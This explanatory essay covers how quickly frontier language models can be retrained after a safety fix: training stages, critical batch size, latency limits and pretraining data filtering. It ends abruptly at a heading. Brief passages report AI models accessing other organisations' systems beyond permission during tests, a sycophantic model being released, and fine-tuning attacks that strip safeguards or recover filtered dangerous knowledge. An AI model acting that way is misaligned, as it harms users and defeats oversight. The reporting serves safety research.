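# How quickly a frontier AI model can be retrained after a safety fix

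## What lies between finding a safety problem and releasing a retrained model?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour comes from training, a long automatic adjustment to examples and scores. A developer who discovers that a model gives out dangerous instructions, deceives its users or attacks systems it had no permission to touch therefore has no faulty line of code to correct. A safety fix is any change meant to remove or reduce such a behaviour. Some fixes change only the software around the model and take hours. Changing the model itself usually requires more training, and training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from scratch occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Adding chips speeds up only some of this work.

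### Weights, gradients and steps

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, but a model with a single weight, w, is enough to show the procedure. Suppose the training data are four target numbers, 2, 3, 4 and 3, which w should match as closely as it can. The loss measures how far off the model is, in this case as the square of the distance between w and a target. The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises or falls as w changes, and here it equals 2 × (w − target). If w starts at 1, the four gradients are −2, −4, −6 and −4, which average −4. The training program then moves w in the direction opposite to the slope, by a small fraction of the slope's size. If that fraction is a tenth, w goes from 1 to 1.4.

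That is one training step, and the four examples whose gradients were averaged are the batch. For the next step, the program recomputes all four gradients at w = 1.4, gets an average of −3.2 and moves the weight to 1.72. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the average loss is lowest.

Two chips could share the first step, an arrangement called data parallelism. One takes the targets 2 and 3 and finds an average gradient of −3, the other takes 4 and 3 and finds −5, and they average their results to get −4, as before. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes the plain form of data parallelism, in which every worker holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch and synchronises gradients with the others after each step. Successive steps cannot be split between chips in this way, because the second step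 needs the value 1.4, which does not exist until the first step has finished.

Training time is therefore the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI pretrained a model with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), in batches of about 8 million tokens. This took somewhat under 700,000 steps. The run lasted about 44.5 days, including time lost to crashes, so each step took between five and six seconds on average. A larger batch would have meant fewer steps, but only up to a point called the critical batch size.

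### The order of the stages

Developers train a model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, starts from random weights, and each later stage starts from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that the previous stage produced. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes this objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where P is the probability the model gives to the token xₜ based on all the tokens before it. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

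After pretraining, developers often train the model further on selected data with the same objective. Many call this phase mid-training, but the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase with less data than pretraining and more than post-training.

Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, and the objective covers only the tokens of the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens whatever scores well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only work on attempts the model already makes. If the model never refuses a certain request, there is no refusal to reward, which is one reason to fine-tune on examples first. Some developers add preference tuning,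 which uses pairs of better and worse answers, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

For the reasoning version of the 32-billion-weight model, Ettinger and colleagues give these times:

| Stage | Training material | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | about 44.5 days |
| Mid-training, then extension to longer texts | two parallel runs on 100 billion selected tokens each, then 100 billion tokens rich in long documents | about 2.5 days |
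| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers with written-out reasoning | about 2 days |
| Preference tuning | pairs of better and worse answers | 18 hours for a set of runs, but several days in practice because the cluster was unstable |
| Reinforcement learning | the model's own scored attempts | about 5 days |

The order is a convention that some developers don't follow. For its largest model, the K2 Team first ran reinforcement learning on five separate copies, each specialising in one field, then merged the copies and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

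Several of these stages shape a model's safety behaviour. Pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge, including whatever a malicious user might want from it. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning produce most of its refusals and its general manner of answering. Reinforcement learning sets the balance between the model's aims. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' approval, among other things, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning also affects conduct during long tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that adding more alignment exercises at this stage reduced what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its actions could do harm.

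Some researchers want safety training to start earlier. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small base models on about 200 million tokens in which the model reasons through both harmful and ordinary requests. In the 4-billion-weight model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 34.1% to 6.6% before any fine-tuning. They chose this stage because safety learned in one stage can fade in the next, and a model later fine-tuned on purely general data may quickly lose its refusals. Their own models largely kept their refusals after fine-tuning. The largest had 8 billion weights, so the result is only suggestive for frontier models.

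Retraining time depends largely on where in the training sequence a developer makes the fix. If the developer changes the pretraining data, every later stage has to be run again. A fix at the very end takes only one short run, though the next round of ordinary training could gradually undo it.

### Where the time goes

Training is one of five parts of the work, and diagnosis comes first. After Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that mattered. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million, and a first automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to read. The investigators also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence it saw, to find out which clues changed its actions. They found no single root cause. A developer in that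 position has to start the repair from a hypothesis and will probably need more than one attempt.

Next someone has to prepare what the model will train on. Zhao and colleagues had the base model write a structured document and a reasoned answer for each of their prompts, had a second model grade the results against a checklist, and sent failures back for up to three more tries. Reinforcement learning also needs an environment for the model to act in, such as a sandboxed computer or a simulated user, and a reliable way to score what it does there. Published training times tend to leave this work out. *K2-Horizon* reports 13.3 days of post-training for the K2 Team's largest model, which has about 375 billion weights, but that figure excludes the gaps in which the team prepared data, ran side experiments or waited for chips.

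The next steps are the training run and then evaluation. The Olmo team took 36 hours to fine-tune its candidates and about 12 more to evaluate them, merge them and confirm a checkpoint. A company with many users does more evaluation. OpenAI lists automatic tests of ability and behaviour, sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model, and safety tests that can block a launch. Sometimes the company has to build the test first. In spring 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and released a sycophantic model.

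The last step is a staged release. OpenAI first gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, then extends it to the rest while staff monitor it for problems. The spring 2025 update took two days to reach everyone, and the fault became clear only after two more days of monitoring.

### Many candidates, few rounds

When a developer doesn't know which fix will work, it can train several at once. Ettinger and colleagues did this when fine-tuning, trying four learning rates (the fraction of the gradient that each step applies) at the same time, each on 256 chips. All four runs finished in 36 hours. Running them one after another on 256 chips would have taken six days.

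This works because none of the four runs depended on the results of the others. Often a run does depend on earlier results. In an invented example, one round of preparing, training and testing takes three days, and getting the fix right takes five rounds because each round's failures show what to change in the next. The five rounds take fifteen days whether the developer trains one candidate per round or a hundred. A hundred candidates would improve the odds that one of them is good, and a lucky third round might make the last two unnecessary. But if the developer trained all five hundred candidates in the first three days, none of them could incorporate lessons from earlier failures.

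*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system in which five AI agents tried to fix one fault in a small model, such as deception or sycophancy. Working in parallel, each agent repeatedly read the results so far, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, submitted it for scoring, and posted the result for the other four to see. A run lasted up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods, or about 30 rounds per agent. Each round therefore took at most about an hour and a half on average. If a run used the full 48 hours, training took up only about a third of that time.

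The scores rose steadily over the rounds on all ten faults. Chen and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' ideas were and found no correlation with how well the agents did. The ideas became slightly less varied while the scores kept rising, which fits with most of the gain coming from refinement over successive rounds and less from variety. However, the target models were tiny, and picking the best of 150 noisy scores exaggerates performance.

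Anthropic reports a larger trial of the same method. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 fixes on an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best fix closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Nobody tested whether the gain would survive extensive reinforcement learning afterwards, and the score covers only ten faults that have good tests. Still, when a benchmark can measure the fault, a model can try dozens of fixes on a strong model within two and a half days.

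Combining changes developed in parallel also adds another round of work. OpenAI's developers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. Each change in the sycophantic update had looked beneficial by itself, and the company's early assessment was that combining them caused the problem. The K2 Team merged its five specialised copies in a few minutes, but it had to evaluate the merged model to find what was still missing before starting the last fine-tuning run.

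### What more chips can shorten

Extra chips speed up work that splits into independent pieces, such as searching millions of transcripts, generating training examples, training competing versions of the model and running automatic tests. They do little to shorten the days people spend working out why a model misbehaved, designing a score that the model cannot cheat, or deciding whether an odd test result should stop a launch. A trial with real users also has to last long enough for them to run into the problem.

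More chips can shorten a single training run by dividing each batch more finely, which makes each step faster, or by processing a larger batch, which may reduce the number of steps. Both methods have limits. Multiplying the fewest steps that reach the target by the shortest possible time per step gives a minimum training time that adding chips cannot reduce. A developer who needs several rounds faces this minimum in each one. Depending on the stage, the minimum may be hours or months, and it may or may not exceed the time that people and users need anyway.

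## Why does adding more chips stop making training faster?

Extra chips can speed up training by allowing larger batches or faster steps, but both have limits. Larger batches stop helping once the gradient estimate is so accurate that averaging over more examples barely improves it. Steps stop getting shorter because each chip operation, and each message between chips, has a minimum duration, however little data it handles.

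### Signal and noise in a batch

The model with a single weight w shows the statistical reason. Suppose its training data are now an endless stream in which the targets 2, 3, 4 and 3 appear equally often, and the training program draws each batch at random. At w = 1, the average gradient is −4 and all four kinds of example have negative gradients, so even a batch of one example moves the weight in the right direction.

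At w = 2.9, close to the best value of 3, the gradients are 1.8, −0.2, −2.2 and −0.2. Their average is still negative, at −0.2, so the weight should rise a little. But a batch of one example might give 1.8, which moves the weight the wrong way, or −2.2, which moves it eleven times as far as the average would.

Averaging over more examples reduces this noise. The variance of the gradients (their average squared distance from the mean) is 2 at both values of w, and the average gradient over B independent examples has a variance of 2/B. The signal, measured as the square of the average gradient, is 0.04 at w = 2.9. A batch of 50 examples reduces the noise to 2/50, or 0.04, which equals the signal. A batch of 5,000 reduces it to a hundredth of the signal, and a batch of 10,000 would give almost exactly the same step for twice the computation.

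The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which noise and signal are equal. Its simple form is the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the square of the average gradient, which is 2/16, or about 0.13, at w = 1 and 50 at w = 2.9. In a model with billions of weights, the numerator is the sum of the gradient variances for all the weights, and the denominator is the squared length of the average gradient, |G|².

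McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what this noise does to the speed of training. They approximated the loss around the current weights by its slope and curvature. If the program moves the weights against the batch's gradient by a fraction ε of its size, the loss falls on average by

ε|G|² − ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here G is the true average gradient, H is the matrix of curvatures, Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The terms in brackets are losses from overshooting, and the last of them comes from noise alone, which is why it shrinks as B grows. With the best choice of ε, the progress per step is

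ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

and ΔL_max is the progress that a step with a noiseless gradient would make. A batch of one ninth of the noise scale achieves 10% of that progress, a batch equal to the noise scale achieves half, and a batch nine times as large achieves 90%. If the curvature is the same in every direction, B_noise reduces to the simple ratio above.

### Trading data for time

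By this formula, it takes 1 + B_noise/B ordinary steps to match one noiseless step. Adding this up over a whole run gives a pair of equations:

S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit)

S is the number of steps a run needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and E is the number of examples or tokens it processes in those steps. S_min is the fewest steps possible, with unlimited batch size, and E_min is the least data possible, with very small batches. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size, B_crit, as E_min/S_min. They calculate it by fitting the equations to complete training runs, and their theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale averaged over the run. A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum data.

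In an invented example, S_min is 1,000 steps and B_crit is 1 million tokens, so E_min is 1 billion tokens. The developer adds chips in proportion to the batch, which keeps each step at five seconds.

| Batch size (tokens) | Relative number of chips | Steps | Tokens processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 1.125 billion | 12.5 hours |
| 1 million | 8 | 2,000 | 2 billion | 2.8 hours |
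| 8 million | 64 | 1,125 | 9 billion | 1.6 hours |
| 64 million | 512 | 1,016 | 65 billion | 1.4 hours |

Increasing the batch size from 125,000 tokens to 1 million makes the run 4.5 times faster for 1.78 times the compute. The next eightfold increase, to 8 million tokens, makes it only 1.78 times faster for 4.5 times the compute. After that, using eight times as many chips saves about nine minutes. No number of chips can bring the run below 1,000 steps, or 83 minutes.

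The critical batch size is therefore a reasonable compromise between training time and compute, and a developer in a hurry can exceed it. Someone who has to replace a dangerous model might willingly use 4.5 times the compute to save an hour on a short run. That increase is much harder to manage for a run that already occupies a large cluster for weeks.

### How to measure the noise scale

Finding the critical batch size directly requires training the same model many times at different batch sizes. The simple noise scale takes much less compute to measure, because a data-parallel run already computes nearly everything needed. On average, the squared length of a batch's gradient equals |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, where |G|² is the signal and tr(Σ)/B is the noise that remains after averaging over B examples. Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations, which can be solved for |G|²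 and tr(Σ).

Suppose each chip handles 1,000 tokens and the squared length of its gradient averages 11. When 100 chips average their gradients, the batch is 100,000 tokens and the squared length is 1.1. The difference of 9.9 is noise that the averaging removed. Dividing it by (1/1,000 − 1/100,000) gives a total variance of 10,000. At 100,000 tokens, that variance contributes 0.1 to the squared length, which leaves a signal of 1. The noise scale is the variance divided by the signal, or 10,000 tokens.

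These lengths fluctuate from step to step, and the signal is a small difference between larger numbers. McCandlish and colleagues therefore keep running averages of the variance and the signal over many steps, then divide the first average by the second.

### What the experiments found

To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained models on tasks ranging from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. They searched for the best learning rate separately at each batch size, recorded how many steps and examples the fastest run needed to reach each of several goals, and fitted the two equations to the results. The fit was close on most tasks. They then compared the critical batch size with the noise scale measured during a single run. Some of their averages over a training run are:

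| Task | Counted in | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | images | 200 | 900 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Compressing and rebuilding images | images | 40 | 2 |
| Predicting news text | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one player against one | game frames | 3 million | 300,000 |

The noise scale clearly separates tasks that can use batches of dozens from tasks that can use millions, but it only roughly predicts the critical batch size for an individual task. Its prediction was within a factor of two for photographs and news text, but ten times too low for Dota and twenty times too low for reconstructing images. McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for these differences. For the largest task, Dota with five players a side, they lacked the resources to measure the critical batch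 size, so they used the batch of over 8 million frames that the Dota team had trained with as a lower bound.

Both quantities grow during training because the average gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the differences between examples remain, as in the model with one weight. For news text, the critical batch size was about 700 tokens near the start, compared with the average of 100,000. A developer could therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later. In theory, the best batch size rises with the square root of the noise scale. The predicted saving on one image task was only about 4%, though experiments showed a somewhat larger saving.

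The text result comes from an LSTM, an older type of network, which read passages of 20 tokens. It isn't an estimate for a frontier model, and the Olmo team already used batches of about 8 million tokens.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, ran a larger set of experiments without relying on a theory of noise. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a model, a data set and a training algorithm. Some workloads used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For each batch size, they counted the steps needed to reach a fixed error on data the model had not trained on.

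In every workload, doubling a small batch halved the number of steps. As the batch grew, the savings shrank and eventually stopped. They began to shrink at batch sizes from 16 to 8,192 examples, depending on the workload, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to 65,536. In the equations of McCandlish and colleagues, the number of steps keeps falling slightly as the batch grows, but at 64 times the critical batch size it is only 1.6% above the minimum. A difference that small would be hard to detect in experiments this noisy.

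*Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (Lee and Jaggi, 2020) later found the same general relationship across various workloads, again after tuning the training settings. The paper also derived the relationship from the known convergence properties of stochastic gradient methods, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of the early experiments.

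The two studies from 2018 disagree about how predictable the limit is. McCandlish and colleagues found that, at a given loss, the noise scale was about the same for LSTMs of different sizes, so a larger model could use larger batches only because it reached a lower loss. Shallue and colleagues found that the model's design mattered even when all versions had to reach the same error. For example, narrower transformers could use larger batches than wider ones, but width made no difference in a simple image network. They concluded that nobody could yet predict the limit for a new workload without expensive experiments.

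### Tuning and the quality of the result

A larger batch usually needs a different learning rate, and the usual shortcut is to raise the rate in proportion to the batch size or its square root. Shallue and colleagues found that neither rule worked reliably, and that for some workloads the best rate fell at larger batch sizes. They advise retuning every training setting whenever the batch size changes, and in most of their experiments they tried 100 combinations of settings for each batch size. For a transformer trained on news text, the fastest settings were at the edge of the range in which training worked, so a small error in the settings could make the run fail.

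A developer who suddenly has eight times as many chips for an urgent fix can't simply multiply the batch size by eight and expect the run to follow the equations. The larger batch requires trial runs first, and although these can run in parallel, they compete for the same chips. Testing large batches before an emergency would avoid this delay.

Some earlier researchers reported that large batches produce worse models. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that they necessarily do, and traced many of the conflicting results to poor tuning or to comparisons that gave each batch size the same amount of data, which meant fewer training steps for larger batches. Large batches sometimes needed extra protection against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely. On ImageNet, batches above 16,384 images reached the target within the training budget only with label smoothing,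 a technique that keeps the model from becoming too certain of its answers.

All these comparisons used losses, error rates or game scores. None tested whether a model trained with large batches refuses the same requests or behaves the same way in unusual situations as one trained with smaller batches. Two language models with equal loss could still differ in these ways, so a developer who changes the batch size has to repeat the safety tests.

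### Where the theory can fail

The derivation of the noise scale considers only the next step. It treats the loss near the current weights as a smooth bowl and picks the step that lowers the loss most at once, which isn't always best for the whole run. McCandlish and colleagues describe how, when a program computes an almost noiseless gradient and searches for the best step size each time, the loss drops quickly for a few steps and then hardly improves. In ordinary runs, they found that the average update was about twice as long as the best single step, and the weights swung back and forth across the steepest directions. The progress formula is therefore inexact, but it still predicted how training speeds at different batch sizes compare.

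The theory also requires a well-chosen learning rate. In one experiment, McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 by lowering the learning rate, raising the batch size, or both. The measured noise scale rose by a factor of 16, then returned to its earlier level when they restored the settings. A developer who measures the noise scale in a run with too low a learning rate will overestimate how large a batch is useful.

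The algebra applies to plain gradient descent, in which each update is proportional to the gradient. Developers usually train language models with other optimisers (rules for turning gradients into updates), such as Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. Adam therefore already takes smaller steps where the gradient is noisy, so the formula for the best learning rate no longer holds. In the experiments, the best learning rate for Adam rose more slowly, scaling somewhere between the square root of the batch size and the batch size itself before levelling off, but the equations for steps and data still fitted the results.

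The choice of optimiser can also change the limit. Shallue and colleagues trained a small image network with plain gradient descent and found that doubling the batch size stopped halving the number of steps at a batch size of 16. With Nesterov momentum, which adds part of earlier updates to the next, this happened at 256. The two optimisers were equally fast at small batch sizes. S_min and B_crit therefore depend on the training method, and newer optimisers may allow even larger batches.

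A small data set sets its own limit, because the noise disappears completely once the batch contains every example.

### The shortest possible step

When a larger batch no longer helps, extra chips can only make each step faster. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. In each step, a forward pass runs from the first layer to the last to produce predictions, then a backward pass runs from the last layer to the first to compute the gradients. The calculation for a piece of text can't reach layer 50 before it has passed through layer 49, no matter how many chips are available.

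Most of the work within a layer consists of multiplying large matrices, and developers can divide it up in several ways:

- Data parallelism gives each chip different text. The chips need to combine their gradients only once per step.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers, and the groups pass their results along.
- Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrix multiplications. The chips have to combine their results after every one or two of them.
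- Expert parallelism is for models in which each token uses only some of the weights, grouped into "experts". Different chips hold different experts.

Developers combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion weights. Its developers split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, using 4,096 chips in total.

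Some of these methods need large batches too. In a simple pipeline with 8 stages, the last stage sits idle until the first piece of the batch has passed through the other seven. If the developer cuts the batch into 8 pieces, the chips are idle 47% of the time (7/15). With 56 pieces this falls to 11% (7/63), but each piece is smaller. Better schedules can remove nearly all the waiting, but they still need at least 15 pieces for 8 stages.

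Small pieces of work are a problem because chips calculate much faster than they fetch data from memory. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that when Nvidia's H100 chip multiplies two square matrices of 8-bit numbers, its arithmetic units stay busy only if the matrices have at least about 900 rows and columns. Below that size, the units wait for data. Dividing the work more finely also means that chips have to send more results to each other.

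When bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second, is the limit, adding chips still speeds up training because each one brings more memory and network connections, but the speedup is less than proportional. The fraction of each chip's capacity that gets used typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips makes training about 1.6 or 1.7 times faster.

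Latency, the time that even a tiny operation or message takes, is a harder limit because adding chips doesn't reduce it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on Nvidia's A100 chip with standard software. A message over a fast network takes around a microsecond, and combining results across eight closely linked chips takes about ten. Their overall estimate was 9 microseconds per multiplication, including communication.

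The simplified model has two multiplications per layer in each direction, or four in total. A step through 100 layers therefore takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. The Olmo team's steps took more than five seconds. If a 100-layer model needed the same number of steps, just under 700,000, the delays alone would add up to about 42 minutes, while the actual run took 44.5 days. Such a run is far from the limit set by latency. The cost of the chips, and their falling efficiency as the work is divided more finely, keep it from being much faster.

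### How large a run fits into three months

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how large a training run could get if it had to finish in three months. They measure size in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations such as a multiplication or an addition. They assume about 20 training tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. Their simpler calculations also assume a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 layers. Under these assumptions, a larger model needs more training steps, so each step has to be shorter to finish within three months.

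Epoch AI estimates that with H100 chips and ordinary networks, efficiency starts to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the point where each chip achieves less than 80% of what it could sustain alone. A faster type of network that was already on sale in 2024 could raise this threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, or a model with 400 trillion weights, no number of chips would finish the run in three months. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

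Small errors in the inputs have large effects on the estimates, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their formulas accurate only to within a factor of ten to a hundred. The formulas also leave out chip failures and some of a real model's calculations, so actual runs would do worse than predicted.

### What changes with a deadline of one week

Three months is a sensible allowance for a new model, but much too long for an urgent repair. In the formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time allowed:

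T_limit ∝ (b/L × t_train/t_L)²

where b is the batch size, L the number of layers, t_train the deadline and t_L the delay per multiplication. The square appears because a deadline twice as long allows twice as many steps, which is enough to train a model with twice the weights on twice the tokens, and that takes four times the compute.

A week is about a thirteenth of three months, so both limits fall by a factor of about 165. The efficient limit for H100 chips drops from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The latency wall drops from 2 × 10³¹ to about 10²⁹ FLOP, enough to train a model with roughly 28 trillion weights.

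Turned around, the same relationship gives the shortest time for a run of a given size:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Shortest time at good efficiency, H100 chips | Latency limit with unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | about 4.5 days | about 3.5 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | about 14 days | about 11 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | about 45 days | about 34 hours |

By this estimate, a developer could repeat the largest known run of 2024 within a week without wasting much capacity. That would take at least 84,000 H100 chips at their full rated speed, and considerably more in practice because chips run below that speed. A run ten times as large could also finish in a week, but less efficiently. The time estimate is uncertain by a factor of roughly three to ten, which is less than the uncertainty in the ceilings because time grows with the square root of compute.

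These times are probably too short for models that train on more text relative to their size. The 32-billion-weight Olmo model was trained on about 170 tokens per weight, compared with the 20 in the estimate. With the same compute and batch size, a run at Olmo's ratio processes about three times as many tokens, so it takes about three times as many steps and its latency limit is about three times as long.

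### What could move these limits

The analysis covers Nvidia chips from the V100 to the H100, so its figures describe hardware from 2024 and earlier and can't simply be applied to a cluster in 2026. They do show that faster arithmetic alone can lower the efficient limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the A100 and 2 × 10²⁸ for the newer H100, whose memory and network connections had not kept up with its processing speed.

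They also simulated better versions of the H100. Cutting all delays tenfold raised the efficient limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP, and connecting every chip at the speed normally available only within a group of eight raised it to 4 × 10²⁹. Together, the changes raised it to 5 × 10³¹. They think a tenfold cut in delays may be the most that anything like present technology can achieve. Epoch AI notes that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware property.

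Larger batches could raise the efficient limit on training far more than any of the simulated hardware changes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with roughly the sixth root of training compute. A few days before they published, Zhang and colleagues reported faster growth in language models. When Epoch AI put that result into the model, the efficient limit for a three-month run rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even steeper relationship from the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard as rather optimistic. The estimate thus varies by a factor of more than 100,000 depending on how fast the critical batch size grows.

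Models with fewer, wider layers would also train faster, since each step would involve fewer calculations in sequence. But a developer would have to choose that shape before the original pretraining run, because it can't change the shape of a finished model to repair it quickly.

### Minimum training time

The invented run of 1,000 steps, at 3.6 milliseconds each, would take a minimum of just under four seconds. Nobody could achieve this, because it would require an unlimited batch size and enough chips to make the arithmetic almost instantaneous. In practice, the developer chooses a batch size somewhat above the critical size and runs each step as fast as the available chips allow. With a batch of 8 million tokens and five seconds per step, the same run takes 94 minutes.

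The limits on batch size and step time also affect each other. Data parallelism is the method least sensitive to latency because its chips communicate rarely, but it needs a batch large enough to divide among them. Once the batch reaches its largest useful size, additional chips have to split individual layers and matrices, which requires them to communicate much more often. A larger useful batch therefore saves time both by reducing the number of steps and by giving each chip enough work to run efficiently.

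The number of training steps usually matters most for a repair, because a developer can't do much about network delays. If the model and the shortest possible step time are the same, a fix that needs 1,000 steps has a minimum training time 700 times shorter than one that needs 700,000. In reinforcement learning, each step also includes the time the model takes to generate its answers or attempt its tasks.

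## How long would it take to repeat pretraining with the fix built in?

Pretraining has far more training steps than any later stage, so repeating it is the slowest way to fix a model. A developer would consider it mainly when the fault comes from the pretraining text. For example, the model might have learned how to make a virus more contagious, or formed a bad impression of how AI systems behave. Later training can teach it to refuse questions about viruses, but the knowledge usually stays in the weights, and anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to recover it.

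### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering the text before training to remove documents about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of selected material in a closing phase called annealing. They used all the text for some models and the filtered text for others.

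The filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for terms on a blocklist and passes those with fewer than two, about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small text classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents, then checks the rest and rejects those that look dangerous. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes all documents with two or more blocked terms, which make up 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

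Filtering adds little time to a rerun. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training, and the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. Documents can be filtered independently, so the work can be split across almost any number of chips. At the same rate per chip, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about eight hours on 10,000 chips. Writing the blocklist and labelling examples for the classifier would probably take longer.

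The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one set of biology questions related to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas other researchers had usually needed only a few hundred to break safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains small adapters to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

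However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a web search. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing text. The tests also measured textbook knowledge in fairly small models, not whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.

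Building the fix into pretraining helps most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. But the developer can't recall copies people already have, so retraining doesn't fix those. A company that keeps its weights private can replace the model with a retrained one, but has less need to, because it controls who may fine-tune the model and can screen requests and answers. By 2025, several frontier developers had said they filter pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

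### Adding examples of good behaviour, early or late

Developers can also add text to the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. The models behaved worse when trained on more documents about badly behaved AI, and their misalignment score fell from 45% to 9% with more documents about well-behaved AI. Post-training weakened these effects but did not erase them.

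The safety mid-training experiments of Zhao and colleagues suggest that such text doesn't have to be there from the start, which matters to a developer in a hurry. Adding a small amount of safety text after ordinary pretraining greatly reduced successful attacks. The two studies measured different things, so their numbers don't show which timing works better.

Changing what a model knows late in training looks harder. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to include false information, then mixed these papers into the annealing phase. They hoped that teaching a model wrong facts would make it even harder to misuse than teaching it none. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with the subject, which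 helped them guess answers, and that the falsehoods were too inconsistent to form a coherent false belief.

A developer who wants to improve a model's behavior therefore has some reason to first try an intervention late in training. If the problem is what the model knows, filtering only the last part of the pretraining data can't remove what it learned from the earlier part. The evidence for this is a handful of experiments with small models, but if it holds for frontier models, robustly removing knowledge is the fix most likely to require pretraining from scratch.

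### How the useful batch grows with the data

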